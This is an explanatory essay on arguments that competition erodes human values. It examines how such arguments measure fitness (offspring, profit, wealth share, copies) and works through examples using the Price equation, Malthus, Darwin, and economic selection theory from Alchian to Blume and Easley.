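# What counts as fitness in arguments that competition erodes values: offspring, capital, copies, replicators and territory

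## What an argument for value erosion needs from a measure of fitness

Value erosion is the loss or shrinking influence of values that people now hold, because holding them is a competitive disadvantage. The claim that unchecked competition tends to produce value erosion draws on population theory, evolutionary biology and economics, and has more recently appeared in writing about the far future. Its proponents largely share one form of argument, but they differ considerably in what they count as winning, often without noting the difference.

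Allan Dafoe, who directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a simple version of the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Many groups may choose not to use a new technology, but if one group gains an advantage by using it, the others eventually come under pressure and either adopt it or lose their resources to "the new, more fit group". Suppose one group had refused because the technology would destroy something it valued, such as its members' privacy. Whether that group adopts the technology or loses its resources, concern for privacy will have less influence on the world.

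"More fit" here seems to mean better at getting and keeping resources. Other writers in this lineage, or upstream of it, have counted other things:

- 1798, Thomas Malthus: numbers of people
- 1859, Charles Darwin: surviving offspring
- 1950, the economist Armen Alchian: realised profits
- 1976, the biologist Richard Dawkins: copies of a replicator, meaning anything of which copies are made and whose nature affects how many
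- 1994, the economist Robin Hanson: copies of an upload, a hypothetical software emulation of a particular human brain
- 1998, Hanson again: speed of expansion through space
- 2014, the essayist Scott Alexander: an unspecified X, whatever the competition at hand rewards

### The argument, premise by premise

A version general enough to cover all of these needs two terms. The unit of selection is the kind of thing whose success somebody is counting: an organism, a fortune, a firm, a copied mind. The currency is the quantity in which they count it. The argument then runs:

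1. Units differ in their values.
2. Some of those values lower their holders' success in some currency.
3. Successors inherit the values of the units they succeed.
4. The competition lasts long enough, on much the same terms, for the differences to add up.
5. Nothing outside the competition resets the result.

So the costly values dwindle. "Dwindle" means a falling share: holders may keep up their numbers, or even multiply, while their rivals multiply faster.

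The argument first requires that competitors differ. If every group in Dafoe's story rejected the technology, none would lose ground to another. The problem starts only when one group adopts it, and proponents usually assume that one will. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) makes the same assumption about people who could use technology to shed parts of their own humanity, arguing that if one person doesn't do it, someone else will. That is plausible with millions of competitors, but less so with five who watch each other closely.

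An argument for value erosion must show that holders of a value do worse on average than non-holders, once all the returns from holding it are counted. Some returns go to the holder. Buyers pay extra for safe cars, so a manufacturer that cares about safety may earn more for caring. Other returns go to fellow holders, so a loss to the individual need not be a loss to the value. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* opens with the standard example, Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for cooperation spreads if c < b × r. Here c is the reproductive loss to the cooperator, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that both carry the same gene by common descent. When the rule holds, cooperators lose by helping, but enough of the benefit reaches other carriers of the gene for it to spread.

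The terms of the competition have to stay roughly the same for long enough that selection can change the population, and that time depends on the length of a round. If non-holders leave 1 per cent more successors in each round, the ratio of holders to non-holders halves about every seventy rounds. That takes some 1,750 years if a round is a human generation of 25 years, and ten weeks if a round is a day. Bostrom (2009) points out that the human species is not in evolutionary equilibrium, since people's present instincts about having and raising children do not maximise fitness and biological evolution takes many generations to reshape them.

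Chance can also outweigh a small disadvantage. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, considers two types whose success fluctuates at random. If the fluctuations are large compared with the average difference between the types, their shares rise and fall until only one type is left, and each type's chance of surviving is about equal to its starting share. A value that nine units in ten hold would then outlast its rival about nine times in ten, even if it put its holders at a slight disadvantage.

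A law, a treaty or a world state might reset the competition by compensating holders of a value for the disadvantage it brings, or by restoring the old shares after every round. The pressure against the value would then remain without producing a net change. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, calls the pressure a tendency and the net change a trend, and gives the example of leaning on his house, which does not move. Showing that competition pushes against a value establishes a tendency. The argument needs its other premises to establish the trend, which is that the value will dwindle.

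### Unit, currency and conversion

"Fitness" was only a placeholder in those premises. It means a unit's expected success in the stated currency, relative to its rivals. The word has no content until someone names the unit, the currency and the rule by which units pass on their values.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, argues that any claim of selection involves a unit, an arena (the set of units in competition), a character (the trait whose average may change) and a target (the quantity that serves as the fitness score). In ordinary natural selection, the unit is the organism, the arena is a population, the character is the heritable part of the organism's traits, and the target is Darwinian fitness. In an argument for value erosion, the character is a value. Authors fill in the other three differently, and some leave them open. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value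 erosion* takes a definition from Dafoe on which competition could spread "forms of life (countries, companies, autonomous AIs)" that lock in bad values. The definition names three very different units but no measure of fitness for any of them. The number of offspring would be a poor measure for countries, which rarely have any, or for companies, which can grow for a century without founding another company.

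Each unit also needs a rule for what counts as its successor. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, says the usual formal account of selection rests on a mapping between two classes, "parents" and "offspring", and reworks it for things that belong to either class only to a degree. Many of the units in this literature are of this kind. A merged firm succeeds two firms, and a copied mind that somebody then edits is partly the successor of the original. We can't say how well the original did until we decide how far the edited copy counts as its successor.

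The term "currency" comes from behavioural ecology, where it means a measurable stand-in for reproduction. An ecologist studying where a bird feeds cannot count the grandchildren that follow from each choice, so she might measure net energy gained per hour and predict that the bird will feed where the rate is highest. She then has to defend the hypothesis that energy per hour tracks reproduction. If hawks hunt over the richest patch, the bird that gains the most energy may raise the fewest young, and she must add a term for danger or choose another currency. Arguments about value erosion often use wealth, energy and territory as stand-ins in the same way, and it is not obvious that they would pass the same test.

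When an argument for value erosion measures success one way in its premises and another way in its conclusion, it has to assume that the first kind of success converts into the second. For example, a couple with one child and a growing fortune is ahead of a couple with five children and debts in capital, but behind in descendants. An argument that starts with thrifty people winning the capital and ends with a world full of their descendants assumes some rate at which capital converts into descendants. If the conclusion is only about who controls the resources, though, capital may be the right measure, and no conversion is needed.

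When a measure of fitness compounds, steady growth produces more than uneven growth with the same average. Frank compares an individual who has two offspring, each of whom has two, with one who has three offspring, each of whom has one. Both lines average two offspring per generation, but the steady line has four grandchildren and the uneven line has three. So a value that makes its holders cautious could look like a handicap in a good year and still increase their fitness over time.

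### Selection and transmission in one equation

Inheritance, the remaining premise, is the one that moves most when the currency changes, and there is a standard tool for keeping it apart from success. George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published it in 1970. For each unit, let z be the amount of some trait it has, w the number of successors it leaves, and Δz the difference between its successors' average trait and its own. A bar marks an average over the population, and so does E. Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages: positive if units with more of the trait leave more successors, negative if they leave fewer. Then:

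Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the same equation with both sides multiplied by w̄. In words, the change in the average trait is a selection term plus a transmission term. The selection term is the change that would occur if every successor exactly resembled its parent. The transmission term covers how successors differ from their parents and gives more weight to parents with more successors.

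A unit contributes w successors whose average trait is z + Δz, so the average trait among all successors is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ leaves (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄, where E(wz) − w̄z̄ is by definition the covariance of w and z.

This applies to a value that units either hold or lack if we score holders 1 and all other units 0, as *The Price equation program* (2018) does for types in general. The average z̄ is then the share of units that hold the value.

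If 50 of 100 units hold the value, and each holder leaves one successor while each non-holder leaves two, then w̄ is 1.5. If successors copy their parents faithfully, the next round has 50 holders among 150 units, so the share drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The equation gives the same change. The covariance is 0.5 − (1.5 × 0.5) = −0.25, which divided by 1.5 is −1/6, and the transmission term is zero. After ten such rounds, the share is 1 in 1,025.

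If a quarter of the non-holders' 100 successors now take up the value, those 25 join the 50 successors that the holders left. Holders then make up 75 of 150, and their share stays at 1/2. The selection term is still −1/6, but Δz is now 1/4 for each non-holder, so the transmission term is (0.5 × 2 × 0.25)/1.5 = +1/6. A fairly modest rate of conversion therefore cancels the holders' twofold disadvantage in number of successors.

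This result doesn't depend on one exact rate of adoption. If a fixed fraction f of the non-holders' successors adopts the value in every round, the holders' share settles at 2f as long as f is below one half. With a quarter adopting it, the share settles at 1/2, and with a tenth, at 1/5, even if it starts far lower. But a fixed fraction assumes that people come to the value on their own, from books, or because something in human psychology leads them back to it. If they pick it up only from holders they meet, adoption falls as holders become rare. If f equals half the holders' current share, that share stays constant. If f is a smaller proportion of the share, the share still falls to zero, only more slowly than it would without adoption. So it matters a great deal whether a value has a source outside its present holders.

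Transmission can also work against a value. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulates 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the generation before. The trait is how unpredictable a song is. Songs become simpler in each of three runs, and the declines look almost identical on a graph. In the first run, singers with simpler songs attract more learners. In the second, learners choose teachers at random but tend to misremember songs as slightly simpler. In the third, singers of complicated songs have prestige and attract the most learners, so selection favours complexity in every generation, but the learners' memory errors outweigh that selection.

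Nettle's explanation is that genes are unusual. DNA is copied faithfully whatever its content, so the transmission term in genetics averages out near zero, apart from special cases, and steady change implies selection. People who pass on songs or values usually have purposes other than accurate copying, and they alter what they pass on in consistent directions. If that is right, seeing a value decline is weak evidence that competition caused the decline, and evidence that a value puts its holders at a competitive disadvantage is weak evidence that it will decline, because both inferences assume that values are transmitted as DNA is.

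The Price equation predicts nothing on its own. Gardner cites critics who compare it to a footballer saying that the way to win a match is to score more goals than the other team. He accepts that the equation is an identity and defends it as a definition of selection. For an argument about value erosion, the limitation matters more than the defence, because the covariance between a value and fitness may change from one round to the next. The argument therefore needs separate reasons to think that holding the value will continue to reduce fitness.

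*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) specifies what reproduces, how fitness is measured and how traits are transmitted. The units are programs that design their own successors. Fitness is measured in the computing resources that humans allot to each program's descendants, and a table of probabilities determines which program designs which. A descendant may have little in common with its parent. Harris shows that fitness in this model need not rise over time and can even fall to zero. He then adds the assumptions that fitness has an upper bound and that every program has at least some fixed chance of reproducing a "locked" copy of itself. Under these assumptions, fitness converges on the highest value that any reachable program has. He proves that the assumptions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. An argument for value erosion still needs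 some such guarantee that descendants will resemble their parents, and competition does not provide it.

### Sorting and cumulative selection

Complex traits such as eyes and wings evolved through cumulative selection, which is many rounds of variation, inheritance and selection, each building on the last. Sorting only changes the mix of existing types, without producing new complex traits.

Sorting does not need reproduction. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann 2025) works through an example of Price's in which a shop has three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a shopper takes the best one. Average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket, although no apple had offspring or improved. If the shopper's handling bruises every apple, lowering its quality by 0.05, the basket's average is 0.85, with a selection term of +0.4 and a transmission term of −0.05.

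Value erosion may require only sorting among existing types. Types that lack a competitively disadvantageous value generally exist already, and a population loses the value when those types come to fill it, so no new adaptation for ruthlessness has to evolve. This weakens the common objection that firms, states or civilisations are too few, or copy themselves too poorly, for real evolution to occur. Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of conditions for evolution, for instance, concerns whether complex adaptations can build up, and a population that fails to meet those conditions can still undergo sorting.

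Harris reviews the textbook result that sorting without mutation raises average fitness only until the fittest type in the original population has taken over. Sorting a population of ordinary firms therefore yields the most competitive of those firms, with whatever scruples it happens to have. Predictions of a world with no trace of human concerns need a supply of new variants with ever fewer of those concerns, which requires either cumulative selection or someone to design them.

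Sotala's comparison is to a case of that kind, Spiegelman's monster. This was a strand of viral RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman supplied in his laboratory with everything it needed to be copied. Shorter strands copied faster, and over many transfers from tube to tube the RNA lost most of its length, including what it would have needed to infect a cell. The process took many rounds of mutation, so it went beyond sorting, but it only removed things. Removal is probably easier than construction, but it still requires a steady stream of variants and fairly exact copying. Anyone who uses the monster as a model should explain where the units in their own argument get both.

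### Fitter and better

Nothing so far implies that the winners are better, or that the change is for the worse. McShea's essay is about how readily people confuse the question of what wins with the question of what is good. He argues that any standard of evolutionary success needs a basis, and that only two are usable. One is human nature, meaning the preferences that people broadly share. The other is what nature "values", meaning only what the evolutionary process tends to promote. The two have no necessary relation, and success by one is not even evidence of success by the other. McShea imagines a species that wipes out its competitors and wrecks the planet's diversity. It would succeed by nature's standard and perhaps fail by ours, and there is no third standard to settle whether it was really a success.

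The shift in standard he warns about can be hard to spot. A writer might measure success by population growth and show that humanity has succeeded for most of its history. When people begin to limit their numbers, the writer counts that as success too, because it makes resources plentiful and lives happier. The writer has switched from measuring what the process promotes to measuring what people want.

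Arguments for value erosion have to use both standards, one to identify the winners and the other to explain why the outcome is bad. This is legitimate as long as each is used only for its own purpose. The judgement that the outcome is bad needs its own defence, which will differ from value to value. Sotala allows that people disagree about which human universals are fundamental and whether losing a particular one would be bad, but expects most people to consider at least some of them worth keeping.

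Even in nature, the standard of success is less definite than the phrase "the fittest" suggests. McShea lists well over a dozen quantities that biologists have proposed as showing long-run trends, including body size, energy use, intelligence, ecological dominance and diversity. Some are linked to natural selection only indirectly or not at all. He sees no way to weight them into one score, and expects that people will at most be able to say that a lineage does very well by one measure, less well by another and very poorly by a third.

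## Offspring: population growth in Malthus, reproductive success in Darwin

Offspring is the oldest of these measures of fitness. Malthus's argument has a growth rate and a limit but no competing types, so it contains no selection. This is the difference from Darwin that matters for value erosion, although people often treat the two as making one argument, in which Malthus discovered population pressure and Darwin extended it to animals and plants.

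### A growth rate and a limit

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus estimated from the United States that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years. He thought food production could at best rise by a fixed amount every 25 years, equal to what the land produced at the start. If both start at 1, population runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 while food runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. After three centuries, or twelve periods, population would reach 2¹² = 4,096 and food 1 + 12 = 13.

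Food per head would then be about 0.3 per cent of its starting level. No population gets that far, because hunger, disease, postponed marriage and what Malthus called vice keep numbers down to what the food supply allows. In his smaller example, food that used to support seven million people has to feed seven and a half or eight million. The poor live worse, wages fall, and fewer people marry until cultivation catches up.

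In Malthus's argument, income per head falls, and it would fall just as far if everybody were identical. If half the population were misers and half spendthrifts, and both groups doubled every 25 years, everyone would get poorer, but each group would still be half the population.

Malthus knew that traits run in families. He discusses sheep-breeding, and allows that careful breeding might change people's size, strength, complexion and perhaps longevity. But he does so in his reply to Condorcet on the perfectibility of man, and does not connect it with the ratios.

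People in the *Essay* do lose values, but through scarcity rather than selection. Malthus imagines the society of equals that the philosopher William Godwin had proposed, and has it collapse within fifty years as population outgrows the food supply and benevolence gives way to "the chilling breath of want". Everyone becomes meaner, but mean people don't outbreed kind ones. A run of good harvests should therefore bring the kindness back, which it couldn't do if selection had removed the people who would be kind in times of plenty.

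### What Darwin counted

Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, say that Malthus prepared the ground for Darwin, and cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer's remark that Malthus had borrowed from a biological generalisation by Benjamin Franklin. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin kept Malthus's idea of population pressure and added that individuals differ in ways that affect how well they fare, and that their offspring tend to inherit these differences. A population's make-up can therefore change while its size stays the same.

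Darwin says he uses "struggle for existence" in a large and metaphorical sense that includes "not only the life of the individual, but success in leaving progeny". His examples include two dogs struggling with each other for food in a famine and a plant struggling against drought at the edge of a desert. The later editions, which Darwin Online compares passage by passage, kept the words about progeny. From 1869 they also used Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest", which has caused some confusion because survival alone is not the right measure of fitness.

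Reproductive success depends on offspring rather than lifespan, so a Pacific salmon that dies soon after spawning may have more of it than a mule that outlives both its parents. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) makes this point with a formal model in which life after the last birth enlarges a population without changing its growth rate. Selection would therefore favour a mutation that gave up all of that life for even a tiny gain in births. A value that only helps its holders live into a comfortable old age adds nothing to their fitness, unless they spend some of that time helping to raise grandchildren.

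### A growth rate for each type

When generations overlap, the timing of births matters as well as their number. The geneticist Ronald Fisher dealt with this through what he called the Malthusian parameter. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), defines it as the long-run rate at which the number of one's descendants grows exponentially. If l(x) is the chance of living to age x, and b(x) is the expected number of births at that age, the parameter is the m that solves

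Σ e^(−mx) l(x) b(x) = 1

where the sum runs over all ages. Each birth counts for less the later it comes, and m is the rate of discount at which a lifetime's births add up to exactly one.

Suppose, ignoring the sexes and early deaths, that early breeders each have two children at 20 and late breeders each have three at 40. Then m is ln 2/20, about 3.5 per cent a year, for early breeders and ln 3/40, about 2.7 per cent, for late breeders. After 120 years an early breeder has 64 descendants in the newest generation and a late breeder has 27, even though late breeders have more children.

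Fisher's parameter keeps Malthus's geometric growth but gives each type its own rate, and the difference between the rates produces selection. Which type wins still depends on conditions. If early breeders have two offspring each and late breeders have three, the early breeders can win while the population is growing, because a later birth adds a smaller fraction to the total. If crowding kills newborns until the population stops growing, the late breeders win instead. Once only one newborn in three survives, three births are enough to replace a parent and two are not.

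### Expected offspring, not actual offspring

If an organism's fitness were just the number of offspring it had, "the fitter leave more offspring" would be true by definition and explain nothing. In an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven (1959), lightning kills one of two identical twins before he has children, and his brother goes on to raise a family. It seems wrong to call the brother fitter, as this definition would, since the twins differed only in their luck.

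The propensity view, which Robert Brandon proposed in 1978 and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, therefore defines fitness as the expected number of offspring. This is the average of the possible numbers, each weighted by its probability given the organism's traits and surroundings. If each twin had a one-in-four chance of no children, a one-in-two chance of two and a one-in-four chance of four, both had a fitness of 2, whatever happened afterwards.

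The philosopher Elliott Sober (2020) argues in *Fitness and the Twins* that evolutionary theory is fundamentally about the fitness of traits, and can leave open whether two particular individuals, such as the twins, were equally fit. That suits an argument for value erosion, which is about how a trait such as honesty affects the people who have it on average. One honest trader's ruin shows very little about that average effect, and a writer who infers that the survivors must have been fitter is assuming what needs to be proved.

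### One generation or many

The propensity view leaves the time horizon open. Among the challenges to it that Sober discusses in *The Two Faces of Fitness* (2001) is why anyone should look only one generation ahead. Consider two types in a world where good and bad generations are equally likely, and where all members of a type share the same conditions:

| | Steady | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring each in a good generation | 1.5 | 3 |
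| Offspring each in a bad generation | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected offspring in the next generation | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Descendants after ten good and ten bad generations | 3,325 | 58 |

Bold has a higher expected number of offspring than Steady but still falls far behind, because growth multiplies across generations. The long-run rate therefore depends on the geometric mean, which is √(3 × 0.5), or about 1.22 per generation, for Bold and 1.5 for Steady.

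The type with the highest long-run growth rate eventually makes up almost the whole population, even if another type has more expected descendants after many generations. Bold's expected number after twenty generations is 1.75²⁰, about 73,000, which is still much larger than Steady's because a few very lucky histories contribute enormous numbers. Yet Steady is ahead in about 87 per cent of possible histories after twenty generations, and in about 99 per cent after a hundred. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) therefore uses the long-run growth rate as its measure. According to the paper, selection on this measure should produce people who dislike risk in general but enjoy a small chance of a large gain.

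Bold loses only because its members share their luck. If their luck were independent, half would do well in every generation, and the type would grow by a factor of 1.75 each generation and win. In an extreme version from Robson and Samuelson, either all the young survive in a given period or all of them die. Each individual's chance of survival can be the same as in a population where a fixed fraction survives every time, but the population whose young live or die together is certain to die out eventually. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) therefore treats people as neutral towards risks that strike individuals independently, and lets them differ in their attitude to risks that hit everyone who made the same choice.

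So values that lead all their holders to take the same gamble do worse in the long run than values that lead each holder to take a separate gamble with the same odds.

### Which preferences survive

Economists connected offspring to values by asking which preferences would last if people with different preferences left different numbers of children. Robson and Samuelson point out that such preferences need not be about reproduction. People evolved to want food, shelter and status because these wants helped people reproduce in past environments.

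*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) joins population growth and reproductive success, which Malthus had kept apart. It models an economy in steady growth where population size depends on people's choices. In equilibrium only the preferences with the highest biological fitness remain, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain.

Crowding plausibly connects these two results. People who work and save too little stop multiplying at some density. Others who use the land better can still raise families at that density, so their numbers grow and the land gets more crowded. The less productive can then no longer replace themselves. This continues until no other preferences could support a denser population.

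The survivors turn out to save at the rate that gives the highest consumption per head that can last from one generation to the next, which economists call the golden rule. In the textbook version, k is capital per head, f(k) is output per head, the population grows at rate n and capital wears out at rate d. Keeping capital per head constant takes (n + d)k of output, so lasting consumption per head is f(k) − (n + d)k. It is highest where one more unit of capital adds exactly n + d to output. More capital raises lasting consumption up to that point and lowers it beyond.

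Hansson and Stuart say that competition for descendants leaves a population whose members act as if they were adding up satisfaction per head across present and future generations, without discounting the later ones. They behave as though their remote descendants mattered as much as themselves, which is close to the opposite of what most writers on value erosion fear.

The selected preferences vary with the environment. In *Natural selection and saving*, the economist Jason Collins (2013) explains that harsh conditions in the model favour hard work and saving, and lead to sparse populations with a lot of capital per head. Hansson and Stuart suggest this might be why people first escaped Malthusian poverty in places with harsh winters. Collins finds this hard to reconcile with the usual Malthusian picture, where high productivity produces dense populations. He also notes that developed Western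 countries save well below the golden-rule rate.

Hansson and Stuart's model assumes that people who consume more are fitter. Low fertility in rich countries is an obvious problem for this assumption. Collins and colleagues observe that Hansson and Stuart do not say how people divide their resources between consumption and reproduction, though "consumption" could perhaps include the cost of raising children. For saving to evolve, the savings also have to reach the saver's own children. Collins points out in *Consumption and fitness* (2011) that theft could prevent this.

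### What the model assumes about inheritance

For thrift to spread, the children of savers have to be savers. Hansson and Stuart leave out sexual reproduction, so a child is in effect a full copy of its parent's preferences. Rogers includes it and gets a very different answer. A child has only an even chance of carrying any rare gene of its mother's, so if a gene makes her sacrifice something for the child, only half the benefit counts toward the gene's spread. This half is the r in Hamilton's rule. The weight on the future then falls by half with each generation, or about 2 per cent a year, and a benefit ten generations away counts for about a thousandth of the same benefit now.

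Both models measure success by the number of descendants, but changing only how parents pass on their preferences turns equal concern for all generations into concern that halves with each generation.

Rogers's figure is also disputed. According to Collins and colleagues, Robson and Szentes object that it depends on identical offspring and a single same-age transfer between mother and daughter, and that no particular rate follows without those assumptions. Observed behaviour fits neither model well. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that people today discount the future by as much as 12 to 20 per cent a year. A standard evolutionary model predicts a rate equal to population growth plus mortality, or roughly 1 to 4 per cent for our hunter-gatherer ancestors. They suggest that shared risks, such as epidemics and failed food supplies, might explain some of the gap. Collins and colleagues conclude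 that evolutionary theory has so far offered little guidance on what the discount rate should be.

Robin Hanson brought this literature into the debate about the far future with *Evolved Preferences* (1997), a mailing-list post in which he asked whether our descendants will want what we want and recommended Hansson and Stuart's paper. He credits them with finding a discount of a factor of two per generation, steeper for young men, but that result appears to be Rogers's. The mix-up matters because Hanson's forecast depends on the difference between the models. He expects people to get better at passing on information by means other than sexual reproduction, and the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to win as a result. He predicts that the future will be dominated by "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", who reason strictly by the rules of probability. Because Hansson and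 Stuart's model does not include sexual reproduction, it fits that future better than the tribal past he cites it for.

### Children who think otherwise

Measuring fitness by offspring relies on a copying process that certainly exists. Fossils, breeding experiments and genomes show what selection on genes has done over very long periods, but there is much less evidence about selection on values. Stefanski and Trew (2022), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, argue that selection for patience is key to explaining why interest rates have fallen for centuries, but safer property and better banks would also have lowered them.

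But children inherit their parents' genes far more reliably than their opinions. Rogers does not fully accept the reply that the capacity for culture itself evolved, so people will tend to learn whatever selection would have favoured anyway. He says a model of natural selection will predict less accurately where culture transmits preferences, though the loss of accuracy may be small. A small loss is more plausible for patience than for a religious doctrine or a belief in free speech.

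Christian monasticism has lasted for some seventeen centuries, even though monks have hardly any children, because people from outside keep joining. The Shakers, an American sect that also required celibacy, shrank from several thousand members to a handful as converts stopped coming.

A value can also decline even when its holders have more children than other people. Suppose they have three children for every two that others have, and nobody else adopts the value. If four in five of their children keep it, its share of the population settles at 40 per cent. If fewer than two in three keep it, the value dies out.

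## Profit and capital: what markets select for

A fortune can compound, as a family can, even if its owner has no children. Writers who describe markets as a kind of natural selection may be measuring fitness by any of three things: whether a firm survives, how much profit it makes, or what share of all wealth its owner holds. These often go together, but not always. If the owner of a profitable restaurant sells the site to a developer for more than the restaurant would ever have earned, the firm disappears and its owner gets richer. A state airline can lose money for decades and survive on subsidies. A value that lowers a firm's profit therefore does not necessarily shorten the firm's life or reduce its owner's share of wealth.

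### Positive profit is enough

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximising profit" is not well defined under uncertainty, because a firm chooses between ranges of possible outcomes. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of ruin, neither is "the maximum". He proposed that economists look instead at which firms survive in the market. Firms survive if they realise positive profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. They only have to do better than their actual competitors, so an inefficient firm can succeed if its competitors are less efficient.

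In Armen Alchian's best-known example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even though none of the travellers planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes purely through sorting, without any driver changing course.

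Long survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won equally often. He reports that just over a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand. The usual formula gives closer to eighty and eight. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many firms started.

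Selection by Alchian's criterion is fairly forgiving, because a value drives a firm out of business only when it costs the firm its whole profit margin. Suppose a bakery refuses to buy eggs from caged hens, which costs it 3 per cent of its revenue, while its rivals make a profit of 10 per cent. The bakery still makes 7 per cent and could be in business in fifty years.

### As if they maximised

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a firm will prosper and gain the means to expand when its decisions happen to match those of a well-informed maximiser of returns, whatever the reasons behind them. Otherwise it will lose resources and can survive only with outside help. He concluded that economists can predict firms' behaviour by treating them as if they maximised returns, much as one can predict where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks the sun.

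Friedman's version counts growth as well as survival, and the bakery does worse by that measure. Its rivals have more to reinvest, so they open new shops, and in time they may push prices down until the 7 per cent is gone. How far this goes depends on how hard firms compete. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote Alchian's colleague Stephen Enke, who claimed that among firms in active competition, only those close to the optimum survive in the long run. The claim doesn't cover an isolated monopoly, which can give up some profit for its owner's principles and still survive.

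A firm with a monopoly can also afford to act on its owner's prejudices. One of Friedman's examples is the hypothesis that racial and religious discrimination in hiring is closely related to monopoly. In a competitive industry, he suggested, discrimination would reflect the wishes of customers and fellow workers, not the prejudices of employers. He expected economists to find this more plausible than sociologists would, and gave no data for it. If he is right, competition erodes a value that most people would be glad to lose, by the same mechanism that threatens the bakery's concern for hens.

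### Firms do not breed

The economist Edith Penrose objected to the biological analogy in 1952. Organisms compete because they multiply, and their offspring inherit their traits. Firms don't multiply or pass on traits this way, so anyone explaining competition between firms has to explain why they try to grow. The obvious answer is that people want profit, which brings back the motives the analogy was supposed to make unnecessary.

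In Alchian's account, imitation plays the role of heredity. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a standard markup or an advertising policy, and their copying errors sometimes produce innovations. In the Price equation, imitation belongs to transmission rather than selection. A firm's values can therefore erode without the firm losing any customers. If the bakery's owner sees that the thriving shops all buy cheap eggs and does the same, the bakery loses the value but stays in business.

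In 1964 Sidney Winter objected that selection can only act on habits that last. Alchian's travellers each stay on one road. If they picked a new road at random every morning, those who found petrol on Monday would be no more likely than anyone else to find it on Tuesday, so the survivors would be no better at finding it. Similarly, the growth of this year's most profitable firms makes an industry more profit-minded only if whatever made them profitable lasts into next year, when the firms are larger and may have new managers.

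Winter later modelled firms that finance their growth from their own profits. According to Blume and Easley, profit maximisers come to dominate the market in the versions he published with Richard Nelson, but prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, which guarantees that one way of running a firm is always the fittest. Nelson and Winter warned that the ranking of decision rules by profitability might change with market conditions. In a 2002 paper, Blume and Easley let prices respond to what firms do. As capital moves towards one kind of firm, prices shift and may make another kind more profitable, so the process need not settle down. In this model, inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

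Profit is also a poor guide to efficiency at any given moment. Suppose one mill makes 100 tonnes of flour from the same inputs that another needs to make 80, but the second mill has no rival nearby and charges 50 per cent more per tonne. The second mill takes in 120 for every 100 the first does, so selection on profit favours it. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson examined whether markets select for productivity or profitability in a 2008 paper. An argument that competition will eliminate everything that doesn't contribute to output has to assume that markets select for productivity. If they select for profitability, a firm can do just as well by finding customers who have nowhere else to buy.

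### Firms that outlive their usefulness to owners

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) found a sharper conflict between survival and profit. In their model, a firm's owners decide each period how much of its earnings to keep in the firm and how much to pay out as dividends. "Maximising profit" means maximising the expected total of dividends, with later dividends discounted. Blume and Easley explain that owners who do this limit the reserves they leave in the firm, so a long enough string of losses will bankrupt it.

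For example, suppose a firm has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 each year and a 40 per cent chance of losing 1. If the owners keep a reserve of 10 and take out everything above it, ten losses in a row will always bankrupt the firm, and such a run is bound to come eventually. If they start with the same reserve and never take anything out, it tends to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches zero is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent.

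In Dutta and Radner's model, the firms that serve their owners best all fail eventually, while some that hoard their earnings survive. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) adds that the long-run survivors can attract investment, and that if new firms are varied enough, practically all the firms left after a long time will be ones that never maximised profit. A founder's vanity about the family name might be one motive that survives this way. But the owners of the bankrupt firms collected dividends for years, and if they invested them well, they may now own most of the surviving firms. Whether maximising profit was a handicap therefore depends on whether we measure success by the survival of firms or by the wealth of their owners.

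### A coin and two fortunes

In the most exact results about economic selection, the unit of selection is an investor, and fitness is measured by the investor's share of all wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, introduce the theory with an economy that has two possible states in each round, which can be represented by the toss of a biased coin.

A coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Ada believes this, but Ben believes the coin is fair. Each round, they both spend a little on consumption and put the rest into two kinds of ticket, one that pays out on heads and one that pays out on tails. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they consume, each expects to do best by dividing the stake in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. Ada therefore stakes 60 of every 100 on heads, and Ben stakes 50.

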